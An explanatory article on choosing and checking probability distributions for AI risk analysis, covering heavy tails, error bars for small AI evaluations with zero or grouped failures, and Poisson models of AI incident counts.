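# Choosing and checking probability distributions in AI risk analysis

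## Distribution families, where they come from and what a tail is

A probability distribution is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible values of an uncertain quantity. AI risk analysis tries to quantify how often and how badly AI systems could cause harm. It uses distributions for quantities such as the score a system would get on a longer test, the number of harmful incidents next year, the damage from one cyberattack, and the year in which some capability arrives. Analysts usually choose a distribution family, which is a set of distributions that share one formula with a few adjustable numbers, called parameters. The bell curve is one such family. Analysts then set the parameters to match whatever data or expert opinion they have.

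The choice of family matters most when data are scarce. With ten thousand test answers, most sensible families give nearly the same average. With a dozen incidents, or none, the chosen family determines whatever the data don't, including the rare extreme outcomes that a risk analyst most wants to know about. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, attributes the field's weak statistical grounding partly to a lack of data on AI's impacts that could be used to fit distributions. More computing does not solve this problem. Monte Carlo simulation draws many random values for the uncertain inputs to obtain a distribution for the output, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes it as "garbage in, garbage out" if the input distributions are poor.

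### Describing an uncertain quantity

A random variable is a quantity whose value depends on chance, or on facts that the analyst does not have. For example, suppose ten invented incidents have losses, in thousands of dollars, of 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5 and 80. The loss from an incident picked at random is a random variable. Its survival function, S(x), is the probability that the loss exceeds x. Two of the ten losses exceed 3, so S(3) is 0.2. A quantile is the value at or below which a stated share of the probability lies. Nine of the ten losses are 5 or less, so 5 serves as the 90% quantile. The median, or 50% quantile, is 2.

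The mean is the average, here 10. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, here 546, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 23. A single incident, the loss of 80, accounts for most of the mean and the variance. Without it, the mean drops to 2.2, while the median stays at 2.

For a quantity that can take any value on a scale, such as a duration, each exact value has probability zero, so we describe the quantity with a density f(x). This is a curve, and the area under it between two values is the probability that the quantity falls between them. S(x), the probability that the quantity exceeds x, is the area under the curve to the right of x.

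### Randomness in the world and ignorance about it

A distribution can describe an outcome that varies by chance or a fixed fact that somebody does not know. Philosophers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic, as *It's all in your head* (2026) explains.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatory or epistemic depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that a die roll is deterministic for anyone with enough microscopic information, so it is random only relative to a model that ignores such detail. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise.

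Suppose that harmful incidents arrive at a steady average rate. Next month's count will vary even if an analyst knows that rate exactly. More data cannot remove this variation, though *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) notes that it can sharpen the estimate of the distribution. The analyst's doubt about the rate itself is parameter uncertainty, which shrinks as incidents accumulate. In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty occur together. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) give the example of the wind load on a building. The wind is random, but the engineer's model of it comes from historical records. Li and colleagues stress that a model of randomness therefore also reflects limited knowledge.

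*It's all in your head* argues that one kind of probability can describe both chance and ignorance, since a person facing an unknown outcome is uncertain either way. That seems right for a single bet, but a reader of a risk estimate still needs to know which of the two its spread represents. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which models AI-assisted cyberattacks, each simulation run draws one value for every parameter and then calculates the result deterministically. All the spread in the output therefore comes from ignorance about the parameters and none from luck varying between years, so a wide range reflects differing opinions about the average.

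### Families and the processes that produce them

The best reason for choosing a family is some idea of the process behind the quantity.

Add up many independent contributions, none of which dominates, and the total tends towards the Gaussian, also known as the normal distribution or bell curve. The result is the central limit theorem. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, the density is

f(x) = exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

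In a normal distribution, about 68% of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean and 95% within two. Human height roughly follows this pattern. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman compares the tallest man on record, at 272 cm, with the shortest, at 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. For the populations of American towns, the ratio of largest to smallest is at least 150,000, which is too large for a normal distribution to fit.

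The theorem requires each contribution to have a finite variance, and even then it approximates only the middle of the distribution, not very large deviations, as *Log-normal distribution from a process that is not multiplicative but is additive* (2013) explains. That paper also shows that sums of skewed positive quantities can look lognormal until a great many terms are added, and only then look Gaussian.

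The lognormal usually arises from multiplication. Start at 1 and, ten times over, either double or halve with equal chance. The result lies anywhere between 1/1,024 and 1,024. Its median is 1, but its mean is 1.25 to the tenth power, about 9.3, because the doublings add more than the halvings take away. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the logarithm of the result tends to a Gaussian, and the quantity itself to a lognormal:

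f(x) = exp(−(ln x − μ)² / 2σ²) / (xσ√(2π))

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln x. The median is e^μ and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2). Economists call the mechanism the law of proportionate effect, which says that growth comes as a percentage of current size. *Generalised cascades* (2009) lists it alongside a theory of breakage, in which every fracture leaves a fragment that is a random fraction of its parent.

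Counts need other formulas. For n independent yes/no trials, each with success probability p, the number of successes has a binomial distribution:

P(k successes) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials succeed. The mean is np and the variance is np(1 − p). If a filter has a 10% chance of missing each harmful request, independently of the others, the chance that it misses exactly two of ten harmful requests is 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸, or 19%.

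Now let the trials become very many and success very rare. Only the average count λ still matters, and the binomial turns into the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events arriving at a constant rate:

P(k events) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

The mean and variance of a Poisson distribution both equal λ, but the mean and variance of real counts often differ. With a Poisson average of two incidents a month, the chance of a month with none is e⁻², or 13.5%, and the chance of five or more is about 5%.

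The same process also fixes the waiting times. Waiting longer than t for the next event means seeing no event in that time, so with a rate of λ per month the wait has an exponential distribution,

S(t) = e^(−λt)

with mean 1/λ. At two incidents a month the average wait is half a month, and the chance of waiting more than a month is again 13.5%. The process has no memory: a long quiet spell does not make the next incident any more or less imminent. The wait for the r-th event is a sum of r exponential waits and follows a gamma distribution, with mean r/λ and density

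f(t) = λʳ tʳ⁻¹ e^(−λt) / Γ(r)

where Γ(r) is (r − 1)! for whole numbers and extends smoothly to the values between them. That extension makes the gamma a flexible shape for positive quantities that have nothing to do with waiting.

The beta distribution covers an uncertain proportion p between 0 and 1:

f(p) = pᵃ⁻¹ (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ / B(a, b)

B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total area 1, and the mean is a/(a + b). A beta arises naturally when an analyst learns about p from trials. If every value of p seems equally plausible at first, then after s successes and f failures Bayes' rule (the rule for updating probabilities on evidence) gives a beta with a = s + 1 and b = f + 1. Eight successes in ten trials give a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.12; eighty in a hundred give 0.79 and 0.04. Used this way, the beta describes the analyst's remaining uncertainty about p, whereas the binomial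 describes chance in the trials.

### How growth produces a power law

The last family is the Pareto, the simplest power law. Above a minimum value m,

S(x) = (m/x)^α

where α is the tail index. With α = 1, doubling x halves the chance of exceeding it. With α = 2, doubling x quarters the chance. The rule is the same at every size, and for that reason physicists speak of scale-free distributions.

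A small change to a process that produces a lognormal can make it produce a Pareto instead. *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions* (Mitzenmacher) illustrates this with Champernowne's model of incomes, in which each income class is twice as rich as the one below. At every step a person drops one class with probability 2/3 or climbs one with probability 1/3, so the expected income does not change (2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2 = 1). This is the doubling-and-halving process again, and without a lower limit it would approach a lognormal. But in Champernowne's model nobody can fall below the lowest class, and incomes settle into a Pareto with tail index 1. Half the people end up in the lowest class, a quarter in the next and an eighth in the one after, so the chance of an income of at least x is m/x, where m is the income of the lowest class.

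Exponential growth that stops at a random time also produces a power-law tail. Suppose something starts at size 1, grows exponentially at rate b, and has a constant chance a of ending per unit of time. To pass size x, it must survive for a time of ln x / b. The exponential formula gives this a probability of e^(−a ln x / b), which equals x^(−a/b), so the tail index is a/b. Something that grows 10% a year and has a 7% yearly rate of ending has a tail index of 0.7.

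A third mechanism is preferential attachment, in which newcomers tend to join whatever is already large, as when new web links point to popular pages. In 1925 the statistician Udny Yule used a version of it to model the number of species in a genus. For flowering plants, his model implies a tail index of about 1.5, and the measured value is 1.5 ± 0.1. Newman thinks the match is probably luck, because the model leaves out extinction. The psychologist Miller showed that a monkey hitting keys at random would also produce a power law of word frequencies. Mitzenmacher takes this as a warning that a compelling mechanism may not be the only one, or the simplest.

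Cascades can also produce long tails. A study question in the AI Safety Book chapter *Tail Events and Black Swans* contrasts shark attacks with forest fires. A shark cannot attack many people at once, but a fire can spread from tree to tree through a connected forest, so a few fires may burn most of the total area. This argument supports a long tail, but not specifically a Pareto distribution. Newman lists American wildfires among quantities that do not follow a pure power law, because the largest fires are rarer than one would imply.

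### Light and heavy tails

A tail is the part of a distribution far from its centre, where extreme outcomes lie. Tails are usually compared with the exponential curve, as in *Modeling biological networks* (2021). A distribution is heavy-tailed if its survival function falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−cx) with c > 0, and light-tailed otherwise. The Gaussian is light-tailed because it falls like e^(−x²). The binomial, Poisson, exponential and gamma are also light-tailed, as is the beta, which has no values above 1. *Insights into Tail-Based and Order Statistics* (2025) observes that the region containing most of the probability is often enough to work with when the tail is light, but not when it is heavy.

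The lognormal is heavy-tailed. Its survival function falls roughly like exp(−(ln x)² / 2σ²), and (ln x)² grows more slowly than any multiple of x, so the tail decays more slowly than any exponential. A Pareto tail with index α falls like exp(−α ln x). Since (ln x)² grows faster than any multiple of ln x, the lognormal's survival function eventually drops below that of every Pareto.

How fast the tail falls determines whether a distribution has a finite mean. We can divide the range of a Pareto into bands, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8 and so on, so that values in each band are twice as large as in the one before. If α is 1, each band is half as probable as the one before, so every band adds the same amount to the mean, and the endless bands sum to infinity. If α is below 1, each band adds more than the last. The mean is finite only if α is above 1, when the contributions shrink fast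 enough to sum to αm/(α − 1). For a lognormal, each doubling eventually cuts the probability by far more than half, so the mean is always finite.

Any actual list of losses has an average, even if the distribution behind it has an infinite mean. Newman explains that this average is no guide to the next list's average, because every so often a single value dominates the total. He estimates a tail index near 0.8 for both solar flares and wars, which is in the range without a finite mean.

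Uncertainty about a rate can produce a heavy tail by itself. In the earlier example, incidents arrive at a constant rate λ. If the analyst doesn't know λ and their belief about it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of two incidents a month, averaging e^(−λt) over that belief gives S(t) = 1/(1 + 2t), which has a power-law tail with index 1. The chance of waiting more than ten months is then 4.8%, compared with 2 in a billion for someone who knows that the rate is two. The tail gets thinner quickly as data come in, because under Bayes' rule each recorded incident adds one to the tail index. After six months with twelve incidents, the chance of waiting more than ten months for the next one falls to between 5 and 6 in a million.

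### One median, one 90% quantile, three families

Suppose we know only two quantiles of the damage from a certain kind of incident, a median of $1 million and a 90% quantile of $10 million. Experts often give just this kind of summary. What is the chance that an incident costs more than $1 billion?

The first distribution to fit is a Gaussian. Its median equals its mean, so μ = 1. The 90% quantile of any Gaussian lies 1.2816 standard deviations above the mean, so σ = 9/1.2816, or about 7.02. A value of 1,000 is then 142 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of exceeding it has more than 4,000 zeros after the decimal point. Worse, zero lies only 0.14 standard deviations below the mean, so the Gaussian puts about 44% of its probability on negative damage and can be rejected without any data.

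The lognormal with a median of 1 has μ = 0, and σ is ln 10 / 1.2816, or about 1.80. Since ln 1,000 is three times ln 10, the threshold of 1,000 is 3 × 1.2816 = 3.84 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale. The chance of exceeding it is about 6 in 100,000.

For the Pareto, S(1) is 0.5 and S(10) is 0.1, so each tenfold increase in the value divides the probability of exceeding it by 5. This makes α the base-10 logarithm of 5, about 0.70, and the distribution's minimum value 0.37. Since 1,000 is two tenfold increases above 10, the chance of exceeding 1,000 is 0.1/25, or 4 in 1,000.

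| Chance that damage exceeds | Gaussian | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.5% | 2% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 6 in 100,000 | 4 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 1.5 in 10 million | 8 in 10,000 |

The Pareto and the lognormal both match everything the experts said. But at 100 incidents a year, the Pareto implies a billion-dollar incident every two and a half years on average, while the lognormal implies one about every 165 years.

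The lognormal also has a mean of 5.0, whereas the Pareto has no finite mean because its tail index is below 1. Its sample average therefore does not settle as the sample grows. A rule of thumb in Newman puts the largest of n draws near the value that one draw in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, makes this precise. For this Pareto, the largest of a thousand incidents is typically around 7,000, which alone adds about 7 to the average. The largest of a million is around 140 million and adds about 140.

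Real damage has a ceiling, but when an analyst adds one to the model, the expected damage depends mostly on where it is set. Counting every loss above a billion dollars as exactly a billion gives the Pareto a mean of about 12 million dollars. Raising the ceiling to a trillion raises the mean to about 105 million.

### Checking a fit

Analysts can check a family against data in several ways. A quantile plot plots the quantiles of the data against those of the fitted distribution, and a good fit produces a straight line. Held-out prediction leaves some observations out of the fit and scores how well the fitted distribution predicts them. Likelihood comparison shows which family assigns the higher probability to the observed data. Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which an interval contains the true value, and it should be 90% for a 90% interval.

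All of these checks are weakest in the tail because few observations fall there. The last points on a quantile plot are single events, so they vary widely from sample to sample. A held-out set rarely contains an extreme. A likelihood adds up over all observations, so the many ordinary ones outweigh the few large ones. Checking the coverage of an interval for a one-in-a-thousand loss takes thousands of cases. Even with a million draws from a power law he had specified himself, Newman found the far end of the histogram noisy.

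In the worked example, suppose that 100 incidents are on record and none cost more than a billion dollars. The chance of such a record is 99.4% under the lognormal and 67% under the Pareto. The record therefore only slightly favors the lognormal, although the two distributions differ by a factor of 66 in the probability that an incident costs more than a billion dollars. Under the Pareto, it would take about 750 incidents to have a 95% chance of seeing even one above that threshold.

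A likelihood comparison on the full record would quickly separate the two families. The Pareto assigns zero probability to losses below 0.37, while the lognormal puts 29% of incidents there, so a few small losses would rule out the Pareto. But those losses wouldn't show which family fits the tail, because a distribution can have a lognormal body and a Pareto tail. Incomes seem to follow this pattern. Mitzenmacher reports that the lognormal fits lower incomes better and the power law higher ones.

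Perrier proposes building such a hybrid on purpose for AI systems that lack a track record. The body is a gamma distribution from comparable non-AI machinery, and with a small probability ε the outcome comes from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts choose ε and the heaviness of the tail, and analysts revise both as incidents come in. Perrier also describes a simpler option, which is to start from the older system's distribution, refit it to new data and test the fit each time. Both are reasonable ways to start, but the revising may take a while. If ε is 1 in 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that a hundred observations will include no draw from the heavy-tailed distribution, which would leave the experts' guess unchanged.

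Choosing between families is a bigger problem when extrapolating beyond the data. Mitzenmacher's survey began with a dispute over whether computer file sizes follow a lognormal or a power law. As long as very large files are rare, either family may fit them well enough. Once bigger memories make large files common, the two families' predictions can differ, and the old data will not be enough to tell which one to trust.

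## Small tests: when the Gaussian error bar fails

Suppose a model answers n test questions, each marked right or wrong. If the questions are drawn independently at random, the number of right answers follows a binomial distribution. Few people dispute that choice, but they disagree about whether to replace the binomial with a Gaussian when putting an error bar around the score. The Gaussian approximation works well on large tests but badly on small ones. It is worst when a model makes no mistakes, which is the result safety testers hope for.

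### The usual error bar

A score is the number of right answers divided by n. That makes it an average of n small contributions, so the central limit theorem applies. Suppose we gave the same model many tests, each with n fresh questions. If its true accuracy is p, its scores would vary around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and for large n they would roughly follow a Gaussian. Statisticians call this standard deviation the standard error. Nobody knows p, so they put the observed score p̂ in its place. Since 95% of a Gaussian lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, the 95% confidence interval is

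p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the standard error is 4 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from 72.2% to 87.8%. If the test were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way should contain the model's true accuracy.

The best-known argument for this error bar comes from the AI developer Anthropic. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) objected that developers usually print the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be luck. He treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger imagined pool, so the interval describes the model's skill on the whole pool. *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), Anthropic's summary of the paper, has "Use the Central Limit Theorem" as its first recommendation.

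The Gaussian error bar has many advantages. The general version of its formula works for any score with a finite variance, including partial credit, and extends easily to other problems. For example, to compare two models on the same questions, Miller takes the difference between their scores on each question and computes the standard error of those differences. Strong models tend to miss the same questions, so this gives a narrower interval than comparing the two overall scores. The same mathematics can be used to work out how many questions a test needs to detect a given difference. In Miller's example, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points four times out of five, with a 5% false alarm rate, takes about 969 questions. He suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000.

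Many tests are short because good questions are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions a mathematics competition with only 15 problems and a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. In its analysis of a 20-question test of tool use, some Gaussian intervals extended above 100% and others had zero width.

### Measuring coverage by simulation

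An analyst can check an interval method by choosing a true accuracy, simulating test results from it, computing the interval and seeing whether it contains the chosen accuracy. Repeating this thousands of times gives the method's coverage, which is how often the interval contains the true accuracy. The check takes only a few lines of code and needs no real data.

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each one they generated 200 datasets at each of four test lengths, 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, which makes 80,000 datasets in all. They computed intervals at 100 nominal levels between 80% and 99.5% and repeated the exercise with five random seeds. They compared five methods:

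- The Gaussian interval is the formula above.
- The bootstrap resamples the observed answers with replacement, here 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the resampled scores.
- The Wilson interval also uses a Gaussian, but it doesn't put p̂ into the standard error. It keeps every value of p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 of that p's own standard errors.
- The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial itself, and keeps every p under which the observed count would not be too extreme. Its coverage is never below the nominal level.
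- The beta interval starts from the assumption that all accuracies are equally likely, so the test results lead to a beta distribution, as in the previous section. The interval runs from its 2.5% quantile to its 97.5% quantile.

The Gaussian and bootstrap intervals fell well short of their nominal coverage on small tests. Even with 100 questions, the 95% Gaussian interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times as often as it should have. The Wilson and beta intervals came close to nominal coverage at every test length, and the Clopper-Pearson interval was wider than necessary.

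For very short tests we can calculate the coverage exactly. If all accuracies are equally likely, then on a three-question test the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 each come up a quarter of the time. With one right answer, the Gaussian interval runs from −20% to 87%, and 99% of the accuracies that lead to one right answer lie inside it. The same holds for two right answers. With none or three right, the interval has no width and contains nothing. Averaging over the four cases gives a coverage of about 50%. The same calculation for the other methods and for ten questions gives:

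| Nominal 95% interval | Coverage with 3 questions | Coverage with 10 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 50% | 77% |
| Bootstrap | 50% | 78% |
| Wilson | 96% | 95% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 99% | 98% |
| Beta | 95% | 95% |

The beta interval's average coverage is perfect by construction, because the simulated accuracies come from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried accuracies concentrated around 17%, 50% and 83%. The beta intervals were then too wide, though the problem shrank fairly quickly as the tests got longer.

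Averaging coverage over all accuracies can also hide poor coverage at the extremes, where safety tests usually fall. A model that fails 1% of the time has an 82% chance of passing all 20 tests in a set, and the Gaussian interval is then a single point at zero, which misses the true rate. Its coverage is therefore only 18%, compared with 82% for the beta interval and 98% for Wilson. The beta interval's lower end is always above zero, so even after 20 passes it excludes failure rates below 0.12%. That matters little if the analyst only wants to know how high the failure rate could be, because an upper bound is then enough.

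### Zero failures

The Gaussian interval has zero width when the observed rate p̂ is 0% or 100%, because its width depends on p̂(1 − p̂). The bootstrap has the same problem, since resampling 20 passes can only produce 20 passes. For 0 failures in 20 trials, both methods give the interval [0, 0] for the failure rate, which implies certainty that the model never fails.

A better bound follows from the binomial. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can rule out, at the 95% level, any p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The upper bound is therefore the p for which

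(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With n = 20, this gives p = 13.9%. A model that fails one time in eight has about a 7% chance of passing 20 independent tests in a row.

For larger n, there is a shortcut. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For n = 20 it gives 15%, already close to the exact answer, and the approximation improves as n grows.

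Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests, sees no failures, and releases a model that people use a billion times. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, so the test results are consistent with as many as 3 million failures. The developer would need 3 billion tests without a failure to lower the bound to one failure per billion uses. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. The bound may be too high if testers pick the hardest requests they can think of, or too low if users think of harder ones.

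The bound shows only how high the failure rate could be. Calculating an expected number of failures requires a prior distribution (a distribution for p before the tests), and here the data do little to correct a poor choice. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the average failure rate after 1,000 clean tests is 1/1,002, or about a million failures in a billion uses. With the same test results, an analyst whose prior is a beta distribution with a = 0.1 and b = 1, which has a median failure rate of about 0.1%, would expect about 100,000 failures in a billion uses. Looking at how close the model came to failing can provide more information from a clean record, as a later section explains.

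### Questions that come in groups

So far we have treated the questions as independent. But reading tests often have several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. The number of right answers then varies more than it would under a binomial distribution. Statisticians call this overdispersion, and it also affects counts of incidents.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. Write sᵢ for the score on question i and s̄ for the average score. The formula adds a term for every pair of different questions i and j in the same group:

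SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

If answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Suppose a test has 100 questions, five on each of 20 passages, and a model gets every question right on ten passages and every question wrong on the other ten. The ordinary standard error is 5 percentage points, but the clustered standard error is 11.2, the same as for a test with only 20 questions.

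The adjustment can be large. Using Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error by a factor of 3.05 on the reading test DROP and 1.88 on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems translated into several languages. On another reading test, RACE-H, the factor was only 1.10.

But the clustered error relies on the central limit theorem too, and now it is the number of groups that has to be large. It is also no help with a clean record, since every score then equals the average and every product is zero. Bowyer and colleagues propose a model that starts further back. Each group t has its own accuracy θₜ, which comes from a beta distribution around the overall accuracy θ:

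θₜ ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

The number of right answers in a group then follows a beta-binomial distribution, which is a binomial whose success probability is random. The parameter d sets how much the groups differ. The correlation between two answers in the same group is 1/(d + 1), so a d of 1 means a correlation of 0.5, and a very large d gives nearly the ordinary binomial. To fit the model, Bowyer and colleagues draw 10,000 random pairs of θ and d, weight each pair by how probable it makes the observed results, and take the interval from the weighted values of θ.

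In their simulations with grouped questions, only this method had correct coverage at every test length. Both the ordinary and the clustered Gaussian intervals had too little coverage on small tests. The comparison again favours this method, because the simulated groups followed the same beta formula that it assumes.

Real test results don't have to follow that formula. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each school mathematics problem into a template and generates many variants. After a small mathematics model had answered the problems, Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 from the pool and checked how often the ordinary 95% interval contained the model's score on the whole pool. With 100 problems from 100 templates, it did so 99% of the time. With ten variants of each of ten templates, coverage fell to 51%. The interval was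 about as wide as before, but the spread of scores had more than tripled. Resampling whole templates, the bootstrap version of clustering, raised coverage only to 85%.

Qiu corrects the interval using the design effect, a long-standing tool in survey statistics. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation within groups. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from questions outside the test but in the same benchmark. With ten variants per template, the design effect is 7.66, so the interval is widened by a factor of its square root, 2.77. After this correction, coverage on the grouped tests was between 93% and 98%. But it fell as low as 76% when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

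The correction also matters when no test fails. If the developer's 1,000 tests were 20 variants each of 50 requests, and the model always treats variants of the same request alike, there are effectively only 50 tests. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 6%.

Government institutes have also moved towards models that represent these groups explicitly. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends explicit statistical models, which can also estimate how hard each question is and how much of the variation comes from each source. The UK's AI Security Institute has published HiBayES, a framework for test results with several levels, such as repeated attempts at questions within subject areas. The institute warns that conventional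 methods can make an AI model look more or less capable than it is. The talk *Analyzing LLM Evaluations* calls Miller's paper "not wrong statistically, but very myopic", because standard regression models already handle most of these cases.

### When the Gaussian is good enough

The disagreement is smaller than the papers' titles suggest. Miller recommends the Gaussian for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works there, though they deliberately don't say exactly how many questions are enough.

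Whether a test is too small for a Gaussian error bar depends on the number of failures as well as the number of questions, which is one reason not to use a fixed number of questions as the cutoff. On any test of 14 or more questions, the Gaussian 95% interval for the failure rate extends below zero if there are between one and three failures. Even a test of 10,000 questions is too small if it has only 2 failures, because the upper end of the Gaussian interval is then 0.048%, compared with 0.072% for the Clopper-Pearson interval.

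The intervals differ little for ordinary scores. With 80 right answers out of 100, the Wilson interval is 71.1% to 86.7%, about one point lower than the Gaussian one. With 800 out of 1,000, the two agree to within about 0.1 points. The Gaussian is therefore fine for a test with several hundred independent questions and a fair number of both right and wrong answers. If the questions come in groups, there must be many groups too. Even on such tests, there is little reason to use the Gaussian for right-or-wrong questions, because the Wilson interval is just as easy to compute with standard software. The Gaussian remains a sensible default for long tests with partial credit, because the Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and simple beta intervals apply only to yes/no results.

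## Counting AI incidents: the Poisson model and clustered events

Analysts who count AI incidents usually work with a rate, such as four incidents a year, because they don't know the number of trials. A tester can count the questions a model answered, but nobody knows how many times people used AI systems last year, or how many of those uses could have caused harm. The standard model for incident counts is the Poisson process, which assumes that incidents are independent and arrive at a constant rate.

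The Poisson model assumes that incidents occur at a constant rate and independently of each other. Recorded AI incidents break both assumptions. A changing rate is fairly easy to handle, but dependence is harder, and it has a large effect on the estimated chance of a very bad year.

### The chance of no incident

The exponential formula for waiting times already gives the chance that nothing happens in a time T. To see where the two assumptions enter, cut T into n short slices. Because the rate λ is constant, every slice has the same chance of an incident, about λT/n. Because incidents are independent, we can multiply the chances of getting through each slice. As the slices get shorter,

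P(no incident in time T) = (1 − λT/n)ⁿ → e^(−λT)

At four incidents a year, the chance of a quiet quarter is e⁻¹, or 37%, and the chance of a quiet year is 1.8%.

If the rate changes over time in a known way, we can still use the formula by replacing λT with the expected number of incidents over the whole period. But if the time slices aren't independent, we can't multiply their probabilities.

### Learning the rate from a count

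An analyst who doesn't know λ can describe their belief about it with a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λᵃ⁻¹ e^(−bλ) and whose mean is a/b. The Poisson probability of seeing k incidents in time T is proportional to λᵏ e^(−λT). Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which gives

λ^(a + k − 1) e^(−(b + T)λ)

The posterior is also a gamma distribution, with *a* + *k* in place of *a* and *b* + *T* in place of *b*. The prior therefore has the same effect as observing *a* incidents over *b* years.

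Suppose the prior has a = 2 and b = 1, and nine incidents occur over the next two years. The updated gamma has a = 11 and b = 3. Its mean is 3.7 incidents a year, between the prior mean of 2 and the observed rate of 4.5, and its standard deviation is 1.1. Averaging e^(−λ) over this distribution gives a (3/4)¹¹ chance, or 4.2%, of no incidents in the third year. An analyst who treated the mean as the exact rate would get 2.6%.

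The update treats the nine incidents as independent. If a single fault caused six of them, the analyst has seen only four independent occurrences, and the updated distribution is too narrow.

### Testing the recorded counts

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the database's totals as 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) gives 149 for 2023, and Surfshark (2023), a security software company, counted 91 for 2022.

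A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, so the variance of the counts divided by their mean should be near 1. A much higher ratio indicates overdispersion. These four counts have a mean of 209 and a variance of about 13,800, so the ratio is about 66. If incidents occurred at a constant rate, chance could not plausibly produce a ratio that high.

But steady growth also spreads the counts out, so the test has to allow for a trend. The best-fitting constant growth rate is 57.5% a year:

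| Year | Recorded | Expected at a constant rate | Expected with 57.5% yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 209 | 93 |
| 2023 | 149 | 209 | 147 |
| 2024 | 233 | 209 | 231 |
| 2025 | 362 | 209 | 364 |

Every recorded count is within three incidents of the growth curve, although Poisson counts of this size would have standard deviations between 10 and 19. Only about one Poisson series in 20 would fit the curve this closely. So the yearly totals show no overdispersion after allowing for growth.

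That is weak evidence of independence. Fitting the curve used two of the four degrees of freedom, and yearly totals can hide week-long bursts. The database also depends on human editors, whose limited time may smooth the totals.

Yearly totals also keep changing as the database adds older incidents. According to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), it added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, of which at least 37 date from 2025 and at least ten from earlier years. Multiplying 148 by four would therefore not give a sensible estimate for 2026.

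Monthly data look less like a Poisson process. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news in many languages. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor collected a record 435 incidents in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326. A Poisson count with a mean of 326 has a standard deviation of 18, so January was six standard deviations above the average. After allowing for growth of 57.5% a year, it was still about four above. A Poisson process would rarely produce a gap this large, even in a record month.

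Differences between organisations are larger still. In a survey of businesses by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported any AI incidents in 2025, and half of those reported between three and five. If every organisation had the same Poisson rate, only about one in 900 of those with an incident would have had three or more. Some organisations probably use AI far more than others, and some may not notice their incidents, so a single rate for all makes little sense.

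### More harm, more use or more reporting

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, name three things that determine a recorded count. In a simple form,

expected records = harm per use × amount of use × share of incidents recorded

If use doubled in a year while records grew by 57.5%, and the share of incidents recorded stayed the same, then harm per use fell by 21%. If use did not change, the same growth in records could mean 57.5% more harm per use, or just more thorough reporting. The yearly counts fit all three explanations equally well.

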